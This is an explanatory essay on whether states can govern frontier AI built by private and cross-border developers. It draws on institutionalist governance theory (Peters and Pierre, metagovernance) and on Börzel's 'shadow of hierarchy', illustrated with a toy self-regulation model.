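# Whether states can govern frontier AI built by private and cross-border developers

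## Who builds frontier AI and what governing it would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, while a narrower one might only read X-rays. A system at the frontier in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later. A developer is an organisation that trains such systems, usually a private company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in the United States, or Alibaba in China. These companies make most of the decisive choices about the technology, and their products cross borders easily. Whether public authorities can govern frontier AI is therefore an open question for both legislators and political theory.

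Some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "state", "government" and "governance". A state is the lasting public organisation that claims the right to make and enforce binding rules for a territory. A government is the set of public bodies that use the state's authority to command, and it can change while the state and its laws remain. Governance is broader than either and means making and carrying out collective decisions, whether by public bodies, private bodies or both. A parliament that passes a safety law is governing, and so is a group of companies that agrees on a testing standard and keeps to it. Political scientists who study institutions divide governance into four tasks: setting goals, making policies fit together, steering behaviour and monitoring results.

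### From the chip to the user

When OpenAI trains a model in a data centre that Oracle, an American cloud company, built for it, several firms and at least three states are involved before anyone uses the model.

Nvidia, a Californian company, most likely designed the processors. Its chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Nvidia does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes virtually every leading AI chip, and the memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These firms own the designs and the factories, and they decide what to make. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and enforce rules about a person, thing or event. Taiwan has it over TSMC's factories,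 and the United States has it over Nvidia. The United States has used its position to restrict exports of advanced chips. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, takes this as evidence that at least some states still hold real power in this area.

The company that owns a data centre's machines may not be the one that trains models on them. Oracle builds sites and supplies processors for OpenAI and Meta, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. It plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to help pay for the work, which gives lenders and shareholders some say as well. Google, by contrast, designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models. The state where a data centre stands has jurisdiction over land, electricity and construction. That state is usually the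 United States, which had 5,427 data centres in 2025 according to Stanford HAI, against 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. These figures count buildings regardless of size, so they are a poor measure of China's computing power.

OpenAI decides which data to train its models on, how long to train them and which safeguards to add. It then holds the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. The state where OpenAI is based has authority over the company, and the state that hosts the data centre has authority over what happens there. Neither state can learn much from the public record. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, and that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

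The developer then decides when to release the model and in what form. The most common form in 2025, used for 45 of the 95, was access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on servers the developer controls. The next most common was publishing the weights for anyone to use, modify and pass on. The home state could delay or forbid a release. In practice, Chesterman reports, the Trump administration has provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and its benchmarking process is classified. A host state, where a foreign developer's systems are sold or have effects, can set conditions for its own market, as the European Union has done for its member states with the AI Act of 2024.

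Once the system is in use, customers decide what to do with it, and the law of the place where they use it applies. The developer's remaining control depends on how it released the system. It can cut off an API customer, but it cannot take back weights that somebody has downloaded.

In this chain, public authority is easiest to see at the two ends, over the supply of chips and the uses of the finished product. Private firms make the choices in between, which Chesterman considers the most consequential: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The home state has legal authority over those firms but does not necessarily use it.

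### How concentrated development is

Companies built the foundations of large language models with private capital, whereas the state designed those of the internet. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recalls that the internet's forerunner, ARPANET, was a US Defense Department project. A defence research agency set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols and universities built the technical foundations. When private firms arrived in large numbers in the early 1990s, they built on what the state had designed.

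Kim supports the contrast by noting that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. For 2025, Stanford HAI attributes a slightly higher share to industry alone, at 87 of 95 notable models, or 91.6 per cent. Five more came from companies working with universities, one from academia and two from other sources. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44 per cent of the total.

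These numbers need some care because they come from a list that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles by hand, and because a model can be "notable" for its historical interest or citations without being near the frontier. The count by country is less settled than the count by sector. The full report counts 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, gives 59 and 35. On either count the United States leads, China is second, and South Korea, third in the full report with five, is far behind.

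Private ownership of AI's foundations does not settle who can govern it. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before deployment, without trying to out-research the biotechnology firms. This example is in slight tension with her claim that AI is hard to govern because nobody, including its developers, knows what it is becoming. Crop regulators only had to examine each organism before it went on sale, so they did not need to know how biotechnology would develop. The analogy works well for the sale and use of AI systems, but it is weaker for risks that arise inside the company, during training or internal use, before there is a product to examine.

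Capital spending is another measure of the imbalance. In the spring of 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion that year, up 77 per cent on 2025, according to company results compiled by the Financial Times and reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. The total has changed little since, although individual companies have revised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' latest guidance to between $720 billion and $740 billion. At the end of October, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years ago.

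The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI systems for the US government on a budget of $11 million. The administration has asked Congress for $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The four companies' planned investment is about 66,000 times CAISI's current budget and about 26,000 times the requested one. Its better-funded British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is a research body inside a government department. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a settlement of £240 million for it in 2025.

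The ratio is easy to overinterpret. The $725 billion was an upper estimate, and Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) describes it as "primarily" for AI data-centre equipment, so some of it pays for other things. Much of the equipment will serve ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's spring forecast to higher memory and component prices, which add no computing capacity. The four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. On the public side, one evaluator's budget leaves out the courts, export-control officials, intelligence agencies and every other regulator. Inspectors also do not need to spend as much as the firms they inspect. Bank examiners, for example, oversee banks without matching their balance sheets. The companies also answer to investors. Chittum describes how Alphabet's shares fell almost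 13 per cent in one day after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value.

The ratio suggests only that a large company can usually pay more than a public evaluator when both want the same scarce engineers or the same processors.

### Three ways in which development crosses borders

Writers who call AI development transnational can mean different things, most plainly that the firms operate in many countries. They hire, sell, rent data centres and buy components across borders. Research teams also span borders, and because Stanford HAI counts a model for every country in which one of its authors works, a single model can count for two countries. Such a company can look for a more permissive jurisdiction, but it also has offices, bank accounts and customers in each country where it does business, and a state can fine it or shut it out of the market. The firms are more tied to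 particular places than the word "transnational" implies, since Chesterman finds the main chokepoints of frontier AI in a small number of jurisdictions.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can download them and run the model on their own machines. A state may still punish the user, or the developer for publishing, but ordering the developer to withdraw the weights won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

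AI agents raise a third difficulty. An agent is a system that operates software itself to carry out a task in many steps, for example by running code, filling in forms or sending messages. Suppose a user in Brazil sets an agent running on a server in Virginia, and the agent breaks into a computer in Germany. The user, the developer and the server are all beyond the reach of the German police, who may not know whom to look for. Chesterman proposes that, at a minimum, AI systems remain attributable to a person, a company or a state. The police would then know whom to pursue, but they would still need help from abroad to do so.

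### Alone, with others, or without states

In his review of Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Chesterman's main complaint is that the book uses "we" more than 400 times. The pronoun hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies, which hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them towards a common end. "Can we govern AI?" is better split into three questions: can a state govern frontier AI alone, can states do it with other states, companies or private bodies, and can anybody do it without states?

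The answers can differ. If one country fails to control a foreign developer, that is evidence against governing alone, but it doesn't show whether a joint effort would work. Safety rules that companies adopt without a legal requirement count as governance without the state only if the companies would have adopted them with no prospect of legislation. Joint action by states can also leave companies unbound. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, as Chesterman notes, UN members committed themselves to keep their digital legislation in line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Each state would still have to pass its own laws to bind the companies.

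A state may fail to govern frontier AI for different reasons, which need different remedies. It may lack capacity, meaning the staff, money, knowledge or equipment to do the job. It may lack will, because those in office prefer not to act. Or it may lack jurisdiction, because the developer or the conduct is outside its legal reach. A rough way to tell which applies is to ask what would have to change. More inspectors would fix a lack of capacity and a different government might fix a lack of will, but neither would give a state authority over a laboratory in another country.

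CAISI is an example of a government body with limited capacity. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about nine times its current funding.

The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of a lack of will. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Chesterman recounts that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. The United States had authority over the developers and a working export control system, so neither jurisdiction nor a general lack of capacity explains the outcome. Lack of will need not mean negligence, since a government may drop a rule because it thinks the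 rule is bad.

The two reasons also overlap. According to figures from Gates and Szakal, the budget request that would raise CAISI's funding to $28 million would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The United States can afford sums of this size, and CAISI has $11 million because politicians have so far chosen to spend the money elsewhere, but the shortage still constrains CAISI in the meantime.

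Britain shows the limits of jurisdiction. In a February 2025 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister told Parliament that "we need to scrutinise all models regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". He said the government would do so by working with frontier companies, and he credited American ones with having led the way in taking security risks seriously. Britain could make testing a condition of sale in its own market, but it has no authority over an American company's training run in the United States. To scrutinise such a run, its institute needs the developer's consent or the US government's help.

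## The institutionalist account of governance and its four tasks

A state may fail to govern because it lacks capacity, will or jurisdiction, but judging whether it has failed requires an account of what governing involves. B. Guy Peters of the University of Pittsburgh and Jon Pierre of the University of Gothenburg have developed a detailed one. They are institutionalists, who explain politics largely through the rules and organisations within which people act, such as parliaments, ministries and courts.

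Peters and Pierre's work belongs to a dispute over how much governing the state still does. From the 1980s many governments privatised public companies, hired contractors to run services and split ministries into semi-independent agencies. Some political scientists concluded that networks of firms, associations and public bodies now did much of the governing, and called this "governance without government". Peters (2002), in *Governance*, puts this view at one end of a scale and the view that only central government can set and reach collective goals at the other. His own position lies between them. Pierre and Peters (2005), in *Governing Complex Societies*, criticise the idea of governing without government and argue that the state is changing rather than declining.

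### The four tasks

In *The Capacity to Govern*, Peters (2003) lists four tasks required to give a society direction: goal setting ("Articulating a Common Set of Priorities for Society"), coherence, steering ("Goal Achievement") and monitoring ("Feedback and Accountability"). Civil aviation is a good illustration, because the state, foreign states and private companies all help keep aircraft safe.

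Goal setting starts from many conflicting lists of what matters. Passengers want cheap tickets and safe aircraft, people near airports want quiet nights, and airlines want low costs. The result should be one ranked list that the society can accept, for instance with safety above low fares. Peters remarks that almost any politician or citizen can list goals, and that the difficulty lies in turning many lists into one. That requires a decision rule, which may be as simple as a majority vote or as complex as a long public deliberation. Every rule has drawbacks. When few actors can block a decision, it is easier to agree on consistent priorities, but more people find their values left out. Goal setting fails when no ranking emerges, or when the participants agree only on the few points that offend nobody. Such a consensus may be politically useful but still give officials little guidance.

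The next task is coherence, which means turning the goals of different ministries, agencies and levels of government into programmes that do not undo one another. An aviation authority that orders longer rest for pilots achieves little if the transport ministry presses airlines to fly the same crews for longer to hold down fares. Foreign rules matter too, since an aircraft may take off under one country's rules and land under another's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes coherence across policy sectors, across levels of government and over time. Coherence over time can suffer when quick reactions crowd out long-term commitments.

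Incoherence is hard to see from inside a single office. Governments work in vertical "silos" such as health, education and transport, and Peters warns that each programme can be efficient while government as a whole is ineffective. He cites two attempts to prevent this. New Zealand set goals for the whole government and, under them, result areas closer to the work of individual organisations. Finland began to build a more sophisticated system because it needed a united position in Brussels after it joined the European Union.

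Steering turns a goal into changed behaviour, using money, staff and legal powers. The conventional instruments are regulation, direct provision and subsidy. In aviation, for example, a state can license pilots, run air traffic control and pay airlines to serve remote islands. It can also publish airlines' safety records and let passengers choose. Peters, using the political scientist Christopher Hood's categories, observed in 2002 that governments were relying less on authority and more on money and information.

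Steering fails when behaviour does not change, or changes without bringing the goal any closer. In *Steering*, the German sociologist Renate Mayntz reviews research on the causes. The government may know too little about the problem or be wrong about what produces it. It may choose an unsuitable instrument or lack the money or legal power to use a suitable one. Officials may carry out the policy badly, and the people it targets may resist. For example, a limit on pilots' hours won't prevent accidents caused by poor maintenance, nor will it prevent accidents caused by fatigue if airlines falsify their rosters and nobody checks.

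Monitoring should use information about what happened to correct policy and establish clearly who was responsible. After a plane crash, investigators reconstruct the last minutes of the flight from its recorders and recommend changes to the regulator, while ministers and company directors may have to answer for what went wrong. Monitoring can achieve one of these aims without the other. Investigators may find the cause of the crash while every organisation involved blames another, or a minister may resign without anyone learning why the aircraft came down.

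Peters gives an example of failure on each side. In the summer of 2003, about 10,000 people died in France from extreme heat. A leader of France's emergency doctors argued that the officials in charge had talked to other officials instead of looking at conditions in hospitals. After the British government privatised the railways, the public still held it responsible for them, even though privatisation can leave a government with few means of improving a service.

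The tasks depend on one another. Without goals, a government has nothing to make coherent and no standard for judging whether its steering succeeded. Without monitoring, it can't tell whether a policy failed because the theory behind it was wrong or because nobody enforced it, and the two problems call for opposite remedies. Doing one task well can also make another harder. Peters suggests that strict hierarchies tend to be good at carrying out decisions but poor at learning about their effects, because they rely so heavily on their own expertise.

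In *Comparative Governance*, Peters and Pierre (2016) list five functions: goal setting, resource mobilization, decision-making, implementation and feedback. Goal setting and feedback carry over from the earlier list almost unchanged, although "accountability" drops out of the name. Steering is split into resource mobilization and implementation, which separates finding the means from using them. An aviation authority with good rules and no inspectors would fail at resource mobilization. Coherence is no longer a separate task and fits best under decision-making. *Decision–Making*, a chapter of the book, treats that function as the defining phase of governance and describes it as making final priorities, allocating public resources, settling disputes and bringing issues to a close. The newer list shows more clearly that someone has to make decisions and pay for them, but the older one suits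 a field in which many authorities make rules at once, because under it a conflict between their rules counts as a failure even when each authority has decided competently.

### Where the approach comes from

The idea of steering goes back to West Germany in the 1960s, when governments openly tried to direct social and economic development and scholars wrote theories of planning. Mayntz breaks steering down into a subject, usually the state; instruments, above all law; a goal; and a target group. The term covers the attempt whether or not it succeeds. When many reforms missed their goals, researchers began to study how officials carried out policies and then how the targets responded. They found that a government's ability to negotiate with its targets depends partly on whether they are millions of households or a few large organisations. Frontier AI developers, like airlines, are few and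 large.

By the 1980s, scholars saw political steering as one mode of governance among several, alongside markets, networks and self-regulation. Mayntz adds that the state normally keeps the right to intervene when self-regulation works poorly. This threat, called the shadow of hierarchy, encourages private actors to compromise. The four-task account keeps the goal, instruments and target from her concept of steering but leaves open who steers.

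The systems theory that the American political scientist David Easton developed in the 1960s describes politics as a loop. Demands and support enter the political system, binding decisions come out, and the effects of those decisions give rise to new demands. Easton defined politics as the "authoritative allocation of values", which roughly means deciding who gets what in a way that people accept as binding. *Comparative Politics* (1966), by Gabriel Almond and G. Bingham Powell, was a leading work of structural functionalism. Structural functionalists listed the functions that any political system has to perform and asked which structures performed them in each country. This let them compare a village council with a parliament, even though the two are organised very differently.

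Peters and Pierre (2008), in *Governance and social complexity*, acknowledge the resemblance and try to repair what they see as a weakness of the older work. In their chapter on decision-making, they complain that functionalists and systems theorists often wrote that "decisions are made" without explaining how or by whom. Peters and Pierre instead ask which actors take part in each function and what those actors do.

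This makes the account more a tool for comparison than a theory of causes. Peters and Pierre conceded in 2008 that it did not yet offer strong explanations of why societies govern themselves as they do. A researcher can use the list as a guide to look for whoever monitors aircraft safety in Brazil and in Norway, but not to predict who that will be.

### Whether the account is neutral about the state

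In both the 2008 article and the 2016 book *Comparative Governance*, Peters and Pierre are agnostic about how governance is provided but give government a central role. In 2008 they called their approach "totally agnostic about how that function [providing governance] is performed", and also wrote that government for the most part remains the "hub" of governance. In the preface to the 2016 book, they again recommend starting from an agnostic position, so that evidence can settle the argument about the state and private actors. The publisher's description of the book states that "effective governance requires a leading role for government".

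The two positions are compatible if the account defines the tasks without specifying who performs them, and gives the state the leading role because it performs them well. Coherence, steering and monitoring can all be defined without mentioning the state. A trade association could reconcile its members' rules, an insurer could change airlines' behaviour through its premiums, and a university could investigate accidents. Whether they would do this as well as a public authority is an empirical question.

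On goal setting, Peters wrote in 2003 that any process for agreeing on a society's priorities "must logically include a mediating role" for public institutions that people regard as legitimate representatives. If this requirement is logical, a private body cannot set a society's goals, and the question about the state's role is settled without looking at any cases. The requirement makes more sense as a prediction that people will probably reject priorities chosen by bodies that do not represent them. Researchers could then test it by looking for a private body whose priorities the public accepted.

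Private networks will probably govern badly on their own, because they face a dilemma that Peters describes. If a network admits every interest, its members will disagree seriously and usually have no agreed way to settle their disputes. If it admits only like-minded experts, it can decide quickly, but people outside it may not accept the result. Doctors, for example, can agree among themselves on a health policy that patients, hospitals and insurers all dislike. A legislature can settle such conflicts by majority vote, and the losers are more likely to accept the result because they knew the rule beforehand. This matters most for decisions that hurt somebody. In *The Governance Problem*, Peters and Pierre (2016) stress that governing often means making and enforcing unpopular decisions, and that no other actor can challenge the state's formal political mandate.

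These arguments rest on how institutions work, and they establish less than "requires a leading role" suggests. In 2008 Peters and Pierre noted that researchers had done relatively little comprehensive analysis of how effective the alternatives to government were. In *The Theory of Governance*, Peters and Pierre (2016) call it improbable that autonomous social actors can govern effectively on their own, which leaves room for exceptions. A mandate doesn't guarantee results either, since Peters observes that attempts to control society from the centre fail as often as not.

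The phrase also does not specify which tasks government has to lead. The US aviation regulator relies on aircraft manufacturers' own engineers for part of the certification of new designs, so government sets the goal but shares the steering. People who think this arrangement is sound and people who think it is dangerous could both say that government has the leading role.

The word "society" raises a further difficulty, because a parliament can rank goals for its own country, but no comparable body ranks them for all the countries where an aircraft lands or an AI system runs. Peters and Pierre recognised in 2008 that policy problems had become less tied to national jurisdictions and that large firms might relocate to escape burdensome policies. They intend the approach to apply at every level from local to global, but their case for government rests on majority rule and a formal mandate,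 which are much easier to find within states than between them.

### Metagovernance

A government can also lead by setting the terms on which other bodies govern themselves. Political scientists call this metagovernance, or the governance of governance. Peters (2008), in *The Two Futures of Governing*, presents it as a response to side effects of earlier reforms. Under the New Public Management, a movement to run the public sector more like business, governments had created agencies with their own managers, moved powers to local authorities and delegated services to contractors and networks. Peters thinks individual services generally improved. But elected leaders lost control over policy, agencies coordinated less, special interests could capture them more easily, and it became harder to say who was responsible when something went wrong.

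Some leaders reacted by putting political allies in charge of public bodies. Others appointed "czars" for difficult problems, as Tony Blair's government did for the British railways. This let ministers say they had acted while shifting the blame elsewhere. Taking back all the powers would have sacrificed the reforms' gains, and the reforms had won supporters. Metagovernance is meant to restore some central direction while leaving agencies and networks much of their freedom.

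Peters describes several instruments for this. The most basic is setting political priorities, because agencies and networks left to themselves each assume that their own programme matters at least as much as any other. Another is soft law, meaning guidelines, benchmarks and frameworks that allow a range of acceptable conduct. A government can also let a body make most of its own decisions but keep control of one thing, usually the budget. Performance management adds measurable targets, which the government negotiates with the body and can tighten each year. For example, an aviation authority might let each airline write its own safety procedures, set a target for reducing dangerous incidents and audit the results.

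Metagovernance gives the "leading role" a more definite meaning. The state sets priorities and checks results, and others do much of the steering. Peters also argues that networks depend on the state more than scholars of self-organisation admit. The state often has to create them, give them access to officials and make their decisions legitimate. If so, a private arrangement that seems to work without government may rely on government support that is easy to overlook.

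The instruments have limits outside the public sector. Peters developed them mainly for agencies, local governments and contractors, many of which depend on public money. Control of the budget gives a government much more leverage over an agency than over a company that raises its own capital, as the large AI developers do. Targets are also harder to use, because a government that depends on a company for the figures may not know whether the company has met them. To apply metagovernance to such a firm, the state would need another source of leverage, such as a licence, access to the market or the credible prospect of legislation.

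### Two objections

Peters and Pierre use a society's need for collective direction as a standard for judging governance. They write that societies may be more or less successful at providing that direction, and the 2016 book has a chapter on governance failure. Peters accepts that treating steering as a "functional prerequisite", something a society cannot do without, brings in an element of functionalism. Critics have long objected that functionalism confuses needing something with getting it. It seems to assume that because societies need direction, some institution must be providing it, and that whatever institutions exist must be there for that purpose, in which case governance could hardly fail. In his paper on metagovernance, Peters defends functionalism on the ground that knowing what governing requires helps to show why decentralised arrangements may fall short.

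The reply answers the charge that functionalists take success for granted, but it does not show that these are the right tasks. The list had four entries in 2003 and five in 2016. Researchers choose such a classification for its usefulness, and those with other interests might choose a different one. The amount of governance a society needs is also uncertain. Peters and Pierre suggest that demand for governance varies with political culture, and that Americans seem to accept less control over society, along with some of the resulting dysfunction. An observer who finds a task undone therefore has to ask whether the society failed at it or never wanted it done.

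Mayntz also objects that theories of steering and governance tend to assume policymakers are trying to solve public problems, when they may be trying to keep themselves or their party in power. The four-task list is open to the same criticism, since it has no category for a government that understands a problem and has the means to address it but gains more by leaving it alone. An analyst using the list would record such a government as having failed at steering. Separating lack of will from lack of capacity partly corrects for this.

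Bevir and Rhodes (2001), in *A Decentered Theory of Governance*, object to how institutionalists explain politics. Institutionalists, they argue, often treat an institution as a fixed set of rules and infer what people will do from their place in it. But people understand the same position differently. Some working-class voters see themselves as middle-class, and others think redistribution is bad for workers. Officials may want more power for their departments, or may care more about interesting work and time with their families. Institutionalists therefore cannot infer people's beliefs from their position. Institutions also have no natural or given form, because people shape them by acting on inherited traditions and changing those traditions when a new belief conflicts with an old one. On this account, governance is the contingent product of political struggles between people with competing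 beliefs.

The most awkward problem for the four tasks is Bevir and Rhodes's claim that people with different traditions see different failings in the same pattern of government. Given the same flight data after a near-collision, an official who regards safety as the airlines' responsibility may see two careless pilots, while one who regards it as the state's may see a regulator that did not act.

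An account that leaves open who performs each task is compatible with much of this criticism. It does not require ministries or networks to have a fixed form, and it can use people's beliefs to explain why the same task falls to a ministry in one country and an industry body in another. Bevir and Rhodes also allow researchers to discuss institutions and rules, provided they interpret what these mean to the people involved. Disagreement about failure is harder to remove, but judging an authority against its own stated goals can narrow it. If a government promises to inspect every airline once a year and inspects only half, officials on both sides can agree that it missed its target, although they may still disagree about whether the target was worth setting.

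The claim that government must lead is easier to challenge. If institutions have no predetermined form, the state's central place reflects particular histories and beliefs and could change with them. Peters nearly concedes this when he writes that the state has been the usual answer to the need for steering, and that solutions that work in one period can soon become ineffective and unpopular.

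## Whether governing requires a state

Peters suggests that the state is only the usual answer to the need for steering, so something else might be able to meet that need. Some political scientists think that companies govern themselves well only when a state could otherwise impose rules on them. Others point to places where foreign powers, customers or the fear of disorder have substituted for the state. A more recent argument is that the largest technology companies already rival states, so a government may be unable to threaten them.

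### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, asks how much government it takes to make other kinds of governance work. She focuses mainly on areas of limited statehood, where the government is too weak to make binding rules and enforce them. She defines hierarchy as the capacity to impose a decision on people who object to it. A firm has some of this capacity through contracts, but it cannot legitimately use physical force unless a government authorises it. A government has a legitimate monopoly on force and a public duty to use it for common ends.

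Börzel places the possible arrangements on a scale, from rules that a government makes alone to rules that private actors make alone.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Hypothetical example for AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public regulation | Government alone | A legislature writes the tests into law |
| Consultation | Government, with private actors taking part | A ministry asks developers to comment on draft tests |
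| Co-regulation | Both, jointly | A regulator and the developers agree on the tests |
| Delegation | Private actors, on the government's behalf | The state commissions a standards body to write the tests |
| Self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy | Private actors, under threat of law | Developers agree on tests to head off a bill |
| Public adoption of private rules | Private actors first, then government | The state makes the developers' agreement binding on all developers |
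| Private self-regulation | Private actors alone | Developers agree on tests and no public body takes part |

She does not count lobbying as governing, or public benefits that are a by-product of ordinary business. A developer that campaigns for a safety law is therefore not governing, and neither is one whose products happen to make people safer. She notes that purely private self-regulation is rare because even a very lean state is usually involved somewhere.

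Firms have little reason to govern themselves for the public's benefit. Negotiating common rules takes time and money, following them costs more, and no public duty obliges a company to bear these costs. A credible threat of legislation gives firms a reason to cooperate, because one that refuses a voluntary agreement may then get a rule it likes even less. The threat also helps keep firms to the agreement. Each member gains by quietly breaking its promises while the others keep theirs, and trade associations can rarely punish members severely enough to stop this.

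A toy example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the threat has to be. Suppose that restraint, such as holding a model back for extra tests, costs a developer 10, while a law would cost it 30. If developers don't restrain themselves, the law follows with probability p. A lone developer that doesn't restrain itself has an expected cost of 30p, so it does better to hold back when 10 is less than 30p, which means p is greater than 1/3.

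Now suppose there are several developers, and the legislature will drop the law only if all of them hold back. One developer thinks that the others will all do so with probability q. If it holds back, it pays 10 for certain and still risks the law if the others let it down, so its expected cost is 10 + 30p(1 − q). If it carries on, its expected cost is 30p. Holding back is cheaper when

10 + 30p(1 − q) < 30p, which simplifies to pq > 1/3.

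If q is 1/2, p has to exceed 2/3. If q is below 1/3, the developer will not hold back even if a law is certain to follow. q can be this low even when each rival is quite reliable. If four rivals each hold back independently with probability 0.75, q is only about 0.32.

These thresholds assume that the cost of restraint is wasted if the law arrives anyway. If the developer can count that cost towards complying with the law, the threshold for p when q is 1/2 falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the others are certain to hold back but the legislature notices a lone breach only half the time, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Self-regulation under threat therefore needs some monitoring, even before a law is in force.

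The probability p also depends on whether the state wants to legislate, has the capacity to enforce the law and has jurisdiction over the developer. If these three conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that all hold, p, is 0.343, barely above the lone developer's threshold. Börzel concentrates on capacity, by which she means resources, a well-coordinated administration and enough independence from those who would block a decision. In the home state of most frontier developers, the will to legislate may be the weakest of the three. A government known to oppose a law poses hardly more of a threat than one that couldn't pass it.

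Peters and Pierre's claim that government must lead fits this account, because a government can lead while doing very little, as long as firms believe it would act.

Governments have the opposite incentives. Cooperating with private actors means giving up some control, so a government strong enough to impose its policy has little reason to cooperate. A weak government could use the firms' money and expertise, but it may fear capture, in which firms bend policy to their own ends. Börzel concludes that a "medium shadow of hierarchy" is what works, meaning a government strong enough to threaten firms but not so strong that it has no use for them.

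This produces Börzel's dilemma, in which a weaker government leaves a society more in need of others to govern in its place but gives those others less reason to do it. By this logic, governance without government is most likely to appear in liberal democracies, where it is least needed. Börzel cites research on countries in political transition that found only limited evidence of it. Weak states there tended to have weak business associations and civic groups as well, so nobody could step in.

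Part of the dilemma applies to rich countries too. Börzel warns that a government that delegated a task because it lacked the ability to do it cannot take the task back when the private actor fails, and may lack the expertise to judge what would serve the public. A well-funded state can be in that position in a single field. If its officials cannot evaluate a frontier model without the developer's help, they will struggle to threaten the developer with a well-designed law or to judge whether its voluntary measures are any good. They could still threaten a crude law, which developers might fear more than a well-designed one.

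### What could replace the threat

Börzel thinks the dilemma can be escaped. Other studies had found that multinational companies and non-governmental organisations provided public goods where governments were too weak to do so. A functional equivalent is an arrangement that does a task usually done by the state. Börzel describes four that could replace the threat of law, and calls each a "shadow" because, like that threat, it works by changing what firms expect to happen.

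One is the shadow of anarchy, where a firm may need some public good so badly that it will provide it if nobody else does. Multinational companies in South Africa, for example, invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS. But they limited prevention and treatment to their employees and their employees' families, and extended the programmes to other people only under pressure from society. An AI developer has a similar reason to protect its model weights from thieves, or to work with competitors to prevent an accident that could discredit them all. It has much less reason to spend money preventing harm to strangers when nobody can trace that harm back to it.

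Outside powers can also supply the threat. An international organisation, or the home state of a multinational company, may hold the company to standards that the local government cannot enforce. Similarly, a host state with a large market can set conditions of access for AI developers based elsewhere. This is the most forceful of the four substitutes, but Börzel points out that it still requires a functioning state somewhere. It therefore shows that a country can do without a threat from its own government, but leaves open whether some government must supply one.

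Markets put pressure on companies with a brand to protect, because campaigners can embarrass them in front of customers who care how they behave. Börzel reports that some multinationals went further, enforcing standards on their suppliers or lobbying governments for stricter rules that would keep competitors out. Chesterman gives markets little attention in *Architecture Without an Architect*, but his earlier review essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), is doubtful about them. Users have an interest in restraining AI companies but trivial leverage individually, and the companies, which do have leverage, have no interest in limiting their own profits. Organised users might do better, as privacy campaigns have shifted markets at least modestly. A bank or hospital chain that buys AI services in bulk may also have more influence than an individual subscriber, because it can write safety terms into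 the contract. None of these buyers has leverage over a developer that gives its model weights away.

Börzel's remaining substitute is community. South African mining companies put pressure on one another because one firm's bad conduct can lower share prices across the sector. Peer pressure requires a small number of firms, which frontier AI has, and an accident at one could bring suspicion on the rest. But the firms are also racing one another, and a developer that expects to win may care little about its rivals' approval.

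OpenAI tried to build a restraint into its structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, which was supposed to free it from the need for financial return, and later added a "capped-profit" structure to raise money for computing and staff. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days and the board was replaced. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman uses the episode to show the limits of working within existing corporate structures.

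The pressures can reinforce one another. For instance, a threat of binding international rules may lead a company to sign a voluntary code, and campaigners can then shame it for breaking the code. The pressures can also interfere with one another, since weak governments may use the presence of outside powers as an excuse to neglect their own duties. Börzel doubts that incentives are enough in the long run, because a company that complies only while it benefits will stop when it no longer does. She suggests that lasting compliance requires persuading people that the rule is right.

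Polycentric governance means governance by several partly independent decision-making centres. For AI these might include a European regulator, an American testing agency, a standards body and a cloud company that sets conditions for its customers. No single centre has to cover everything, and each can try a different approach and learn from the others. Chesterman accepts that this allows for experiment and suits a world of many powers, but considers it an optimistic interpretation of international efforts when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. Coverage is also uneven. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none.

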